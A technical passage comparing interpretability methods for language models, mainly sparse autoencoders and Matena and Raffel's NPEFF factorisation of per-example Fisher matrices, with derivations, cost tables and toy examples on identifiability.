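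In one case study by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single direction along which the activations varied a lot. A version trained on outputs, and also on the activations in later layers, had two. When they replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, the network's output barely changed, at least after the first token, which suggests that hundreds of the ordinary SAE's latents described something that hardly mattered to the network.

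Training on the output alone produced latents that differed from one run to the next, and it let the network reach a similar output through different computations in the later layers. A method meant to reveal the original computation shouldn't change it, which is a reason to include the later activations in the loss.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) makes a smaller change. Its gradient SAEs still use TopK, but choose the $k$ latents partly by gradients with respect to the activation, not the parameters. Suppose one latent has strength 3 and shifts some output by 0.1 per unit, while another has strength 1 and shifts it by 2 per unit. Ordinary TopK ranks the first latent higher, although it shifts the output by 0.3 and the second shifts it by 2. The paper reports that gradient SAEs' reconstructions preserve the network's performance better at the same sparsity,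 and finds some evidence that their latents are better for steering.

*Transcoders* predict an MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse latents, so they approximate the MLP's computation rather than reconstructing activations at one point in the network. Published comparisons conflict on whether they do this as accurately as SAEs reconstruct activations.

### What activations have in their favour

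Activations take very little compute to collect. For one Yahoo question, Matena and Raffel needed about 0.013 seconds on a single graphics processor to record SmolLM2's activation, 0.4 seconds for a gradient and 3.5 seconds for a per-example Fisher matrix. For all 100,000 questions, that comes to about 22 minutes, 11 hours and four days. Training the SAE took another hour and a half, compared with about three hours for NPEFF's factorisation, though on smaller datasets the SAE took longer to fit. Collection and fitting together took about two hours for the SAE and about 100 hours for NPEFF.

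Unlike the gradient for "Education", activations also don't favour one answer over the others. The activation at the end of the residual stream determines all ten logits, so it reflects whatever raised the Family score. Matena and Raffel accept this advantage but add that activations contain a lot that is irrelevant to the prediction.

The best-supported use of SAEs may be finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained SAEs on news headlines, then looked for latents that predict how many readers engage with a headline. Other SAEs, trained on speeches in the US Congress, produced latents for tax cuts for the wealthy and for complaints that Congress was failing to act. The researchers want to learn about headlines or speeches, so it doesn't matter to them whether the language model uses the latents. The results are therefore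 good evidence that SAEs find recognisable concepts, but weak evidence that they find factors.

### The version compared with NPEFF

An SAE describes activations at individual tokens, whereas NPEFF and gradient clustering describe how a network processes a whole example. To compare them, Matena and Raffel took one activation per example, from the output of the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They scaled these activations to unit length and trained a TopK SAE on them, with 32 active latents per example. They treated each latent as a component, whose top examples are those on which it activates most strongly.

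Each SAE had as many latents as NPEFF had components on the same task. Both had 2,048 for the Yahoo questions and for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. Both had 512 for SST2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and for CLINC150, which sorts requests to a digital assistant into 151 categories. Each SAE was trained only on prompts from its own task.

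SAEs for interpreting language models are normally much larger, and researchers train them on general text:

| | Baseline on SmolLM2 | An SAE for Gemma-2-2B | The largest SAE for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 23,700 to 133,838 task prompts | 500 million tokens of web text | 40 billion tokens |
| Latents | 512 or 2,048 | 73,728 | 16 million |
| Place in the network | End of the residual stream | Layer 12 of 26 | Five-sixths of the way through |

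The Gemma SAE from Korznikov and colleagues has 32 latents per activation dimension. The SmolLM2 baseline has about two per dimension on Yahoo and TriviaQA. On SST2 and CLINC150 it has only 512 latents for 960 dimensions, so it cannot represent more features than dimensions, even if the network does. That ability is the usual reason for preferring an SAE to a method like SVD, although sparsity could still help the SAE find better directions.

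The choice of where to train an SAE may also matter. Gao and colleagues chose a layer near the end of the network, but early enough to avoid specialisation in predicting the next token. That specialisation should be strongest at the output of the residual stream. This output suits a method for explaining predictions because it contains the full result of the computation, but earlier steps may have left little trace there. Researchers often train SAEs on many layers to capture more of the computation. One public collection for the Gemma 2 models contains more than 400 SAEs.

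It is harder to say whether training on the task data alone put the SAE at a disadvantage. Training ran through about 210 million activations, using each CLINC150 prompt nearly 9,000 times. A general corpus would have offered far more variety. However, Shi and colleagues describe a test on GPT-2 small in which SAEs trained on a single task gave better control over the model's behaviour on that task than SAEs trained on general text. The researchers had tuned the general SAEs less, which may explain part of the gap.

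Matching the number of components makes the lists easier to compare, and a much larger SAE would have had trouble learning from so few prompts. The baseline's latents correspond to SmolLM2's predictions less often than NPEFF's components do, but this result applies to a small SAE at the end of the network, trained only to reconstruct activations. Matena and Raffel did not test end-to-end or gradient SAEs, which were designed to leave out information that has little effect on the output.

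## Factorising per-example Fisher matrices

NPEFF splits per-example Fisher matrices into components. These matrices reflect only what affects the output, but they are far too large to store, so much of Matena and Raffel's method consists of ways to shrink them.

### The Fisher matrix of one example

Write $p_y$ for the probability that the network gives to answer $y$ on input $x$, and $\ell_y$ for its logarithm. The per-example Fisher matrix is

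$$F(x) = \sum_y p_y\,\nabla\ell_y\,\nabla\ell_y^\top,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the parameters.

An example's Fisher matrix is a weighted average of one matrix per possible answer. Each answer's matrix is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by that gradient's transpose. The weight is the probability that the network gives to the answer, so the calculation doesn't use the correct label. For the ballet question, the Education matrix gets 57 per cent of the weight, Family 35 per cent, and each of the other eight about 1 per cent.

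The link to KL divergence comes from a Taylor expansion. Let $\delta$ be a small change in the parameters. The divergence between the old and new distributions is the average fall in log-probability, with the answers weighted by their old probabilities. If $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average with these weights, the divergence to second order in $\delta$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell_y]^\top\delta \;-\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \ell_y]\,\delta.$$

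The first term is zero. Since $\nabla\ell_y = \nabla p_y / p_y$, its average is $\sum_y \nabla p_y$, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. For the second term, differentiating once more gives

$$\nabla^2\ell_y = \frac{\nabla^2 p_y}{p_y} - \nabla\ell_y\,\nabla\ell_y^\top.$$

The first part again averages to zero, and the second averages to $-F(x)$. So

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta.$$

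We can check this on the ballet question. If $\delta$ changes the Family logit by $t$ and leaves the others alone, the formula gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.35 \times 0.65 \times t^2$. When the logit falls by 0.5, this is 0.028, close to the true divergence of 0.027. Disabling all of the processing behind "toddler" lowers the logit by 3.5, and the formula then gives 1.39, while the true divergence is 0.80. The matrix therefore describes small changes well but only roughly estimates the effect of removing a whole factor.

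Matena and Raffel reason that a parameter change affects the output on an example if and only if it disrupts some module that the network uses there, so those modules should be reflected in $F(x)$. This argument is less convincing when processing is redundant. If either of two modules is enough to raise a score to its maximum, a small change to one of them has almost no effect on the output, so neither module will be reflected in $F(x)$.

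### True and empirical Fisher matrices

Many machine learning papers instead use the *empirical* Fisher matrix, which replaces the average over the network's own distribution with the gradient for the label in the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, object that this is not a statistical estimate of the true Fisher matrix, because the labels don't come from the network's distribution. Across a dataset, the two matrices converge if the network can match the distribution that produced the labels and has seen enough data for its size, but Kunstner and colleagues think practical networks are unlikely to meet these conditions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models generalise grammar, adopts the empirical version and notes that the two versions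 agree in expectation when the model's predictions match the data distribution.

The difference matters more for a single example, because the argument for convergence relies on averaging over many labels and each Yahoo question has only one. If the forum filed the ballet question under Family, the question's empirical Fisher matrix would be the Family gradient times its transpose. That matrix has no general link to the KL divergence, and computing it requires a label.

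Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one answer from the network's distribution and taking the gradient of its log-probability gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix, with about the same compute as the empirical version. The errors in such estimates tend to cancel over a whole dataset, but a single sample is a poor estimate of the matrix for one example, so Matena and Raffel use a better method.

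### Making the record small enough

*Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) calculates that the Fisher matrix for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries. Matena and Raffel's first version of NPEFF, from 2023, included a variant that kept only the diagonal, which holds one non-negative number per parameter, the average squared derivative with respect to that parameter. A stack of these diagonals can be factorised with ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. But the diagonal ignores how parameters act together. If one output depends on $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and another on $\theta_1-\theta_2$, their Fisher matrices can have identical diagonals and differ only in the off-diagonal entries.

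The 2023 version also covered image models and a small network compiled from a known program. Later versions focused on language and at first included a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The June 2026 version applies NPEFF to SmolLM2 and GPT-2 and uses only the variant with rank-1 matrices.

That variant rests on an exact shortcut. Let $G(x)$ be a matrix with one row per answer, whose $i$-th row is $\sqrt{p_i}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_i$. Then

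$$F(x) = G(x)^\top G(x).$$

For a Yahoo question, $G$ has ten rows and one column per parameter. It holds the same information as the full Fisher matrix in over three billion numbers instead of $10^{17}$. Keeping $G$ for 100,000 questions still takes too much storage, and for tasks with many possible answers even computing $G$ is infeasible.

TriviaQA is the extreme case, because the distribution covers SmolLM2's whole vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Each row of $G$ needs its own backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient. Matena and Raffel avoid this by first forming a vector $q$ with entries $\sqrt{p_i}\,\log p_i$ and treating $\sqrt{p_i}$ as a constant during differentiation, so that the derivative of $q$ is $G$. They multiply $q$ by a random matrix $A$ with only 16 rows and differentiate the 16 results. This gives $AG$, and

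$$(AG)^\top(AG) = G^\top A^\top A\,G \approx G^\top G \quad\text{if } A^\top A \approx I.$$

Sixteen backward passes, each involving every token, replace 49,152. CLINC150, which has 151 intents, uses eight passes. The other two tasks have few enough answers to need no approximation.

The condition $A^\top A \approx I$ holds only on average over random choices of $A$. With 16 rows, $A^\top A$ has rank at most 16, so it can't be close to an identity matrix of size 49,152 for any single choice. The resulting record is therefore right on average but noisy for any one question, and the noise should be worse when the network spreads its probability widely. This often happens on TriviaQA, where Matena and Raffel measured a mean entropy of 4.43 nats in an earlier version of their paper, the same as an even spread over 84 tokens.

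Next they shorten the rows from hundreds of millions of entries to 16,192, or 8,192 for TriviaQA, using a sparse random projection like the one Marks and colleagues used on gradients. For each of the 16,192 projected entries, the method divides the parameters into blocks of 506, picks one entry at random from each block, and adds up the picked entries with random signs. Even this sparse projection matrix would have over ten billion non-zero entries, so a random number generator recreates them from a seed each time they are used. The rows exclude the embedding parameters, as in the other gradient methods, and also the layer normalisation parameters.

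For CLINC150 and TriviaQA, a further step cuts each record to four rows. The SVD of the projected matrix is $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and Matena and Raffel keep the four rows of $\Sigma V^\top$ with the largest singular values. They can drop $U$ because $U^\top U = I$ makes it cancel in $G^\top G$. The later steps therefore never use information about which answer each row came from.

Finally, they scale each record so that $G^\top G$ has a *Frobenius norm* of 1, meaning its squared entries add up to 1. Without this step, a few atypical examples with very large matrices would dominate the factorisation. But scaling also removes differences in overall sensitivity between examples. With two possible answers, $F(x)$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for a prediction made with 99 per cent probability. Scaling removes this 25-fold difference. A component's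 coefficient on an example therefore describes the component's place in the pattern of sensitivity, and a high coefficient doesn't mean that disturbing the component would change the output much.

After all this, the record of the ballet question is about 162,000 numbers.

### The factorisation

For $m$ examples and $C$ components, NPEFF solves

$$\min_{W,\,h}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\|\,G_i^\top G_i - \sum_{j=1}^{C} W_{ij}\,h_j h_j^\top\Big\|_F^2 \qquad\text{subject to } W_{ij}\ge 0.$$

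All examples share the vectors $h_j$, which Matena and Raffel call *pseudo-Fisher* vectors, and each example has its own coefficients $W_{ij}$. The entries of $h_j$ can have either sign, because $h_j h_j^\top$ never contributes negative sensitivity. Since 1970, psychologists have fitted nearly the same model, called INDSCAL, to describe how different people weigh a shared set of dimensions when judging similarity.

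The algorithm alternates between the coefficients and the vectors. Write $F_i$ for the record $G_i^\top G_i$ and $R_i$ for its current reconstruction $\sum_j W_{ij} h_j h_j^\top$. The coefficient step is

$$W_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; W_{ij}\,\frac{h_j^\top F_i\, h_j}{h_j^\top R_i\, h_j}.$$

The numerator is the example's actual sensitivity along $h_j$, and the denominator is the reconstruction's sensitivity along the same direction. The coefficient rises when the reconstruction has too little sensitivity along $h_j$ and falls when it has too much. Both quantities are non-negative, so the coefficient never becomes negative. The update is the usual one for NMF with a different numerator and denominator.

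Suppose a network has two parameters and its output on an example depends only on the first, so that $F$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Let the components be $h_1 = (1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Along $h_1$, the actual sensitivity is 1 and the reconstructed sensitivity is 0.68, so the first coefficient rises to 0.74. Along $h_2$, the actual sensitivity is 0.36 and the reconstructed sensitivity is again 0.68, so the second coefficient falls to 0.26. Two more updates bring the coefficients to 0.93 and 0.13. Although $h_2$ overlaps with the first parameter's direction, the updates gradually shift the weight to $h_1$, which explains the example fully.

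The vector step is ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$:

$$h_j \;\leftarrow\; h_j + 4\eta\sum_{i} W_{ij}\,(F_i - R_i)\,h_j.$$

Each example moves $h_j$ towards directions in which its reconstruction has too little sensitivity and away from directions in which it has too much. Examples with higher coefficients move it more. Neither step requires forming the large matrices, since $h^\top F h$ is the squared length of $Gh$, and $Fh$ is $G^\top(Gh)$.

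The vectors start at random values, and the coefficients start as random numbers between 0 and 1. For the first 1,000 steps, Matena and Raffel freeze the coefficients and train only the vectors, which they found crucial. A random direction in 16,192 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given record, so the sensitivity along it is tiny and the coefficient step would shrink the coefficient drastically. Setting the coefficient to zero can even reduce the loss at this stage, because a very bad reconstruction is worse than none. Once a coefficient reaches zero, it stays there, since the update only multiplies it. They then train the vectors and coefficients together for 3,000 steps. Finally, they scale each $h_j h_j^\top$ to unit norm and adjust the coefficients to match, so that coefficients are comparable across components.

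Both steps of the algorithm use the records and vectors only through dot products, which random projection of the parameters roughly preserves. Matena and Raffel prove that if the projection preserved dot products exactly, the algorithm would produce the same coefficients as on the full records, and its vectors would be projections of those found on the full records. With approximate dot products, the result holds only approximately, and small errors could lead the optimisation to a different solution.

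There is no proof that the algorithm finds the best solution, or even that it converges. Matena and Raffel argue informally that neither step should increase the loss if the learning rate is small enough, and since the loss can't fall below zero, it must settle somewhere. In practice it did settle, with a reported loss on CLINC150 of 10,436 for 23,700 records. Each record has a norm of 1, so reconstructing every record as zero would give a loss of 23,700. If the reported figure is the sum in the objective, 512 components left about 44 per cent of the records' total squared norm unexplained. Some of that is presumably noise from the approximations, but some may be processing that no component covers.

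Once the vectors are learned, a researcher can keep them fixed and repeat the coefficient step to find the coefficients of a new example. This makes it possible to reword a question and check whether a component is still present.

### From a component back to the parameters

The factorisation returns vectors of 16,192 numbers, each a signed sum over hundreds of thousands of parameters. Perturbing a component in the network requires a direction in the full parameter space. This means finding a vector $u$ such that $Au = h$, where $A$ now denotes the projection of the parameters and $h$ is the component. Infinitely many vectors satisfy this because there are far more unknowns than equations.

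*Compressed sensing* picks one by assuming that the original vector was sparse, with nearly all entries at or near zero. Matena and Raffel solve

$$\min_u\;\|u\|_1 + \frac{1}{2\mu}\,\|Au - h\|_2^2,$$

where the first term penalises non-zero entries and $\mu$, which they set to $4\times10^{-5}$, controls how much the penalty counts. Their algorithm starts at $u = 0$ and repeats two operations. It moves $u$ a little way in the direction that reduces the mismatch $Au - h$, and then it moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting it to exactly zero if it would change sign. On the first pass, this amounts to spreading $h$ back over all the parameters and keeping only those with the largest values. The procedure needs products with $A$ and its transpose but never $A$ itself, so it works with entries recreated from the seed, and it takes at most a few seconds per component.

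Matena and Raffel expect the component vectors to be sparse for two reasons. Large networks have more parameters than necessary, and the gradients for many of them are consistently insignificant. Each component should also involve only the parameters relevant to one factor, which makes its vector even sparser.

Those are reasons to expect some sparsity, but recovering the factors requires a great deal of it. By a standard result for random projections, recovering a vector with $k$ non-zero entries out of $n$ requires at least a few times $k\log(n/k)$ measurements. With 16,192 measurements and more than 300 million parameters, $k$ can be no more than about a thousand, or roughly three parameters in a million. A factor that involved even one full attention layer would have far more non-zero entries than that.

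It may be safer to treat the recovered vector as a direction worth testing than as showing where the factor is. Matena and Raffel partly treat it this way, as they chose one of the solver's settings for giving the best results when they perturbed the network. Those perturbations affected a component's top examples much more than random examples, so the recovered directions contain useful information even if they are incomplete.

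### G-NPEFF

G-NPEFF replaces $G(x)$ with a single row, the gradient $g$ of the log-probability of the network's top answer, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Each example's matrix is $gg^\top$, scaled to unit norm. Matena and Raffel compare this matrix to a per-example empirical Fisher matrix, but it uses the predicted answer instead of the correct one.

For a task with two answers, such as SST2, G-NPEFF loses nothing. The gradients of $\log p_1$ and $\log p_2$ are both multiples of $\nabla_\theta(z_1 - z_2)$, so $F(x)$ has rank 1 and, after scaling, equals the G-NPEFF record. G-NPEFF also saves only a little time on these tasks, because two rows take only slightly longer to compute than one.

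For Yahoo, G-NPEFF saves much more time, and its factorisation needs 10 GiB of memory instead of 35, but here the records differ. Matena and Raffel recommend G-NPEFF when there are few possible answers, when the network makes very confident predictions on most examples, or when only the factors behind the top answer are of interest. In other cases, it tends to miss factors that favour answers other than the top one.

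The advice about confident predictions may be too generous. Suppose the top answer has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the others share the rest in proportions $w_k$. Let $d_k$ be the gradient of $z_k - z_{\text{top}}$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$F(x) \approx \varepsilon\sum_k w_k\, d_k d_k^\top, \qquad gg^\top \approx \varepsilon^2\Big(\sum_k w_k\, d_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k w_k\, d_k\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

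Both the Fisher matrix and G-NPEFF's matrix shrink as the network becomes more confident, but scaling to unit norm undoes that, so any difference in their form remains however small $\varepsilon$ is. Whether they differ depends on how the network divides the probability it doesn't give to the top answer. The two matrices coincide if one runner-up has nearly all of that probability. If there are several runners-up, the Fisher matrix keeps a separate term for each, whereas G-NPEFF adds their directions together before forming the matrix.

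### Costs

Matena and Raffel report times for SmolLM2 on a single A6000 graphics processor:

| | SST2 | Yahoo | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 60,000 | 100,000 | 23,700 | 133,838 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 10 | 151 | 49,152 |
| Components | 512 | 2,048 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Seconds per Fisher record | 0.49 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Seconds per gradient | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
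| Seconds per activation | 0.0036 | 0.013 | 0.0034 | 0.014 |
| Hours for all Fisher records | 8 | 97 | 53 | 86 |
| NPEFF factorisation | 15 min | 3.3 h | 11 min | 2.4 h |
| G-NPEFF factorisation | 7 min | 48 min | 3 min | 35 min |

The Yahoo record takes about nine times as long as a gradient, as expected for ten backward passes. CLINC150 has the slowest records even though it uses only eight projections. Its labels are whole phrases, such as "replacement card duration", so the network must compute the probability of 151 possible endings for every request.

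In every case, collecting the records takes more than 95 per cent of the total time. Matena and Raffel identify this as the obstacle to using NPEFF on much larger models. But the collection is easy to divide among machines, because each record depends on only one example.

The factorisation could be run for much less time. On CLINC150, Matena and Raffel tried stopping each stage once the loss fell by less than a set amount over ten steps. They counted a component as *prediction-tuned* if its 16 top examples all received the same prediction, and as *LnP-tuned* if those examples shared the same correct label but not the same prediction. The full run took 649 seconds and produced 22.7 per cent prediction-tuned and 21.3 per cent LnP-tuned components. A 39-second run produced almost the same share of prediction-tuned components (22.5 per cent) but fewer LnP-tuned ones (16.2 per cent). In an 18-second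 run, the shares were 18.0 and 10.0 per cent.

The NPEFF paper's explanation is that the algorithm learns prediction-tuned components first because they usually represent dominant factors, which account for more of the loss. Stopping early to save time would therefore lose mostly the weaker factors, which NPEFF is supposed to be good at finding. There is little reason to stop early, because the factorisation takes up only a small part of the total running time.

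### How much the approximations matter

To test the approximations, Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF on 40,000 TriviaQA questions with 256 components and varied the settings. They compared two runs by matching each component with the one in the other run whose coefficients had the highest cosine similarity to its own, then averaging these similarities.

Each record can be reduced to a few rows with little effect on the result. When SVD was used to reduce each record from 64 projections over the outputs to four rows, the result had a similarity of 0.87 to the run with all 64. Changing only the random seed gave 0.88. Keeping one row gave 0.75. The eigenvalues of the records fall off quickly, so a few directions contain most of each matrix.

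The number of projections matters more. Runs with 16, 4 and 1 projections had cosine similarities of 0.79, 0.67 and 0.51 to the run with 64. Matena and Raffel's conclusion that even a single projection can produce fairly similar components seems optimistic, because a cosine of 0.51 corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees, and coefficients are never negative, so even unrelated components would usually score above zero. Their main TriviaQA experiment used 16 projections, and a similarity of 0.79 is clearly below the 0.88 that comes from changing the seed, so some of its components may well depend on which random projections were drawn.

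The alternative to projection is sampling, where each row is the gradient for one answer drawn from the network's distribution. With the same number of rows, most results were similar, except that the share of prediction-tuned components fell from 27.4 to 18.7 per cent on TriviaQA, and the share of LnP-tuned components fell from 20.5 to 11.3 per cent on CLINC150.

Both falls probably happen because a sample contains information only about the answers it includes. On TriviaQA, even the top token is often improbable enough for the sample to miss it. On CLINC150, a network that predicts the wrong intent may give the correct one a probability of 1 per cent, and eight samples would include it only about 8 per cent of the time. A random projection mixes all the answers into every row, so none is missing, although improbable answers still have little weight. Matena and Raffel suggest using more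 projections on examples where the network spreads its probability widely, but leave this to future work.

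## What each method can recover in principle

Every method keeps only some of the information about a prediction, which limits what it could find even with unlimited data and compute. We illustrate these limits with a small example that we made up for this comparison.

### Two factors and three answers

A network gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One factor raises A's logit, and a small parameter change along the unit direction $u$ strengthens it. Another raises B's logit, and a change along $v$, at right angles to $u$, strengthens that one. C's logit depends on neither. So $\nabla z_A = u$, $\nabla z_B = v$ and $\nabla z_C = 0$, and the gradient for the predicted answer is

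$$\nabla\log p_A = u - (0.5u + 0.3v) = 0.5u - 0.3v.$$

The second factor has a minus sign because anything that raises B's logit lowers A's probability.

Suppose gradient clustering has formed one group centred on $u$ and another centred on $v$, using examples on which only one factor acts. Our gradient has a cosine of 0.86 with $u$ and −0.51 with $v$, so clustering puts the example in the $u$ group, and we can't tell from the result that the second factor was involved. A run with more clusters might give the mixture its own group, but we still couldn't tell that this group shares a factor with the $u$ group.

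Swapping the probabilities of A and B makes the network predict B. The same factors are active, but the gradient becomes $-0.3u + 0.5v$. Its cosine with the first gradient is −0.88, so clustering would treat the two examples as nearly opposite.

A sparse sum of gradients, like the one behind Rosser's atoms, can represent both factors exactly, with coefficients 0.5 and −0.3. But the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which is 0.8, while a single atom along the gradient would need a coefficient of only 0.58. If this mixture is common, the penalty therefore favours a single atom for it. Separate atoms become worthwhile when the proportions vary from example to example and the dictionary is too small to hold an atom for every mixture.

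Given equal numbers of the original and swapped examples, SVD returns the directions $u-v$ and $u+v$, neither of which is a factor.

The Fisher matrix is

$$F = 0.25\,uu^\top + 0.21\,vv^\top - 0.15\,(uv^\top + vu^\top).$$

G-NPEFF uses the outer product of the predicted answer's gradient, which is the same except that it has 0.09 in place of 0.21. If we scale both matrices to unit norm and fit them with the components $u$ and $v$, NPEFF's coefficients are 0.64 and 0.54, while G-NPEFF's are 0.74 and 0.26. So G-NPEFF detects the second factor but gives it less weight. NPEFF also depends much less on which answer the model predicts. The Fisher matrices of the original and swapped examples have a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.78 for G-NPEFF's matrices.

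Finally, suppose the network's activation contains a feature for each factor, with strengths 1 and 0.8, and a third feature, such as the language of the question, with strength 2 and no effect on the three logits. The parameters that produce the third feature have zero gradient, so neither clustering nor NPEFF can detect it. Of the three families, only an SAE can. If the SAE allows only two active latents, it keeps the third feature and A's feature and drops B's.

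### Components that are contrasts

The Fisher matrix contains a cross term, $-0.15\,(uv^\top+vu^\top)$, which no non-negative combination of $uu^\top$ and $vv^\top$ can produce. The components $u$ and $v$ therefore leave 30 per cent of the matrix's squared norm unexplained. We can see what is missing by writing the Fisher matrix as a sum over pairs of answers:

$$F = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j)(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j)^\top.$$

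To prove this, write $d_i$ for $\nabla z_i$ and $\bar d$ for the average $\sum_i p_i d_i$. Since $\nabla\log p_i = d_i - \bar d$, the Fisher matrix is the covariance of the logit gradients,

$$F = \sum_i p_i\,(d_i-\bar d)(d_i-\bar d)^\top = \sum_i p_i\, d_i d_i^\top - \bar d\,\bar d^\top.$$

The sum over pairs is half the sum over all $i$ and $j$. Multiplying out its brackets gives the same expression.

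In our example, the identity becomes

$$F = 0.15\,(u-v)(u-v)^\top + 0.10\,uu^\top + 0.06\,vv^\top.$$

Two factors give three terms. The largest is for $u-v$, the contrast between A and B, so NPEFF could return a component for this contrast as well as one for each factor. With ten answers, there are 45 such contrasts.

For the ballet question, the Education–Family pair has a weight of $0.57\times0.35 = 0.20$, which is 72 per cent of the total over all pairs. Unless the gradient differences vary a lot in length, the record of this question is mostly a contrast between those two topics. A component fitted to it would be strong on questions where the network gives both Education and Family substantial probability. The component couldn't show which answer the processing favours, because $u-v$ and $v-u$ give the same matrix.

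A contrast can also be a real factor. A network might have a part that responds to differences between two topics by raising one logit and lowering the other. The Fisher matrix doesn't distinguish this single factor from two competing factors, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as examples on which only one of the supposed factors acts.

The identity also shows that adding the same vector to every logit gradient leaves $F$ unchanged. NPEFF therefore can't detect processing that raises all the answers' logits equally, which is reasonable because such processing doesn't change the distribution over those answers.

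### Tasks with two answers

With two answers, the identity has a single term. Let $d = \nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2$. Then

$$F = p_1 p_2\, dd^\top, \qquad \nabla\log p_1 = p_2\, d, \qquad \nabla\log p_2 = -p_1\, d.$$

NPEFF's and G-NPEFF's matrices are both multiples of $dd^\top$, which is why scaling makes them identical.

This applies to SST2 because Matena and Raffel take the probabilities of "Negative" and "Positive" from SmolLM2's output and rescale them to add up to 1. Over the full vocabulary there would be many more pairs, and the two methods would differ.

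Unlike the matrix, the gradient changes sign with the predicted answer. After scaling, the predicted answer's gradient is $d/\|d\|$ when the network predicts answer 1 and $-d/\|d\|$ when it predicts answer 2. If two reviews have the same $d$, but the network considers one 51 per cent likely to be positive and the other 49 per cent, their gradients point in opposite directions even though the network processes them almost identically. Clustering the gradients can therefore split the examples by predicted class, and the scores on SST2 support this.

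Records of rank 1 also limit NPEFF. Suppose two factors both favour the positive answer, so that $d = u+v$. If a non-negative sum $\sum_j W_j h_j h_j^\top$ equals $dd^\top$, take any $x$ at right angles to $d$. Then

$$0 = (d\cdot x)^2 = \sum_j W_j\,(h_j\cdot x)^2.$$

None of the terms on the right is negative, so all of them are zero, and every component with a positive coefficient must be parallel to $d$. A perfect fit would therefore use a single direction for each example, as clustering does, except that the direction has no sign. The same holds for G-NPEFF with any number of answers.

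On two-answer tasks, several components can share an example only if the fit is imperfect, as it is in practice. On 30,000 SST2 sentences, 512 components left 39 per cent of the records' squared norm unexplained, and 2,048 left 32 per cent. NPEFF can therefore assign several factors to one example on these tasks only when it has too few components to fit the records closely. With three or more answers, the Fisher matrix can have a higher rank, so several components can combine without error.

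### When a factorisation is unique

A method can recover factors reliably only if the records have one best decomposition. A decomposition is *unique*, or *identifiable*, if any other decomposition that fits equally well differs only in the order and scale of its pieces. A unique decomposition can still be wrong, as in the example with swapped probabilities, where the SVD is unique up to sign but returns the wrong directions.

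Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which the first version of NPEFF applied to the diagonals of Fisher matrices, does not generally have a unique solution. The solution is unique under *separability*, which requires, among other things, that every factor in the network has at least one monogenic example, meaning an example that contains only that factor. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both factor matrices as a strong condition that most datasets don't meet.

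*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives a weaker condition. An exact factorisation is unique if both of its tables are *sufficiently scattered*. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains informally that a table's rows must be spread widely enough among the possible mixtures, but needn't include pure cases. With three components, for example, six rows are enough if they cover all six ways of mixing two components in a ratio of three to one.

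The condition applies to the parameters as well as the examples. To meet it, many parameters would have to belong mostly to a few components, which is doubtful if skills share as many neurons as they did in Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark's networks. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the two tables are unlikely to both meet the condition in practice. Usually only the sparser one does.

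The current version of NPEFF uses the INDSCAL model, a sum of shared rank-1 matrices. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Let $k_H$ be the largest number such that any $k_H$ of the component vectors are linearly independent, and define $k_W$ in the same way for the columns of coefficients. For a symmetric model like this one, an exact decomposition into $C$ components is unique if

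$$C \le k_H + \tfrac12 k_W - 1.$$

If the vectors and coefficients are *generic*, meaning they have no special relations to each other, these numbers are as large as they can be. For Yahoo, with 2,048 components, 16,192 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the right-hand side would be 3,071, so the condition holds easily.

Contrasts are not generic, however. The vectors $u$, $v$ and $u-v$ are linearly dependent, so $k_H$ is 2. With three columns of coefficients, the right-hand side is at most 2.5, which is less than the three components. The theorem then gives no guarantee. Our example shows how uniqueness can fail, because its Fisher matrix also equals

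$$0.38\,rr^\top + 0.08\,ss^\top, \qquad r = 0.75u - 0.66v, \quad s = 0.66u + 0.75v,$$

up to rounding. This fits the one example with only two components, neither of which is a factor.

More examples can help determine the components, because NPEFF doesn't allow negative coefficients. If only the first factor acts on some example, that example's Fisher matrix is a multiple of $uu^\top$, and by the argument about rank-1 records, an exact fit must contain a component parallel to $u$. Similarly, examples with only the second factor require a component parallel to $v$, and examples on which both factors act but C has almost no probability require one parallel to $u-v$. In this idealised case all three components are determined, but the one parallel to $u-v$ is still a contrast between the two factors.

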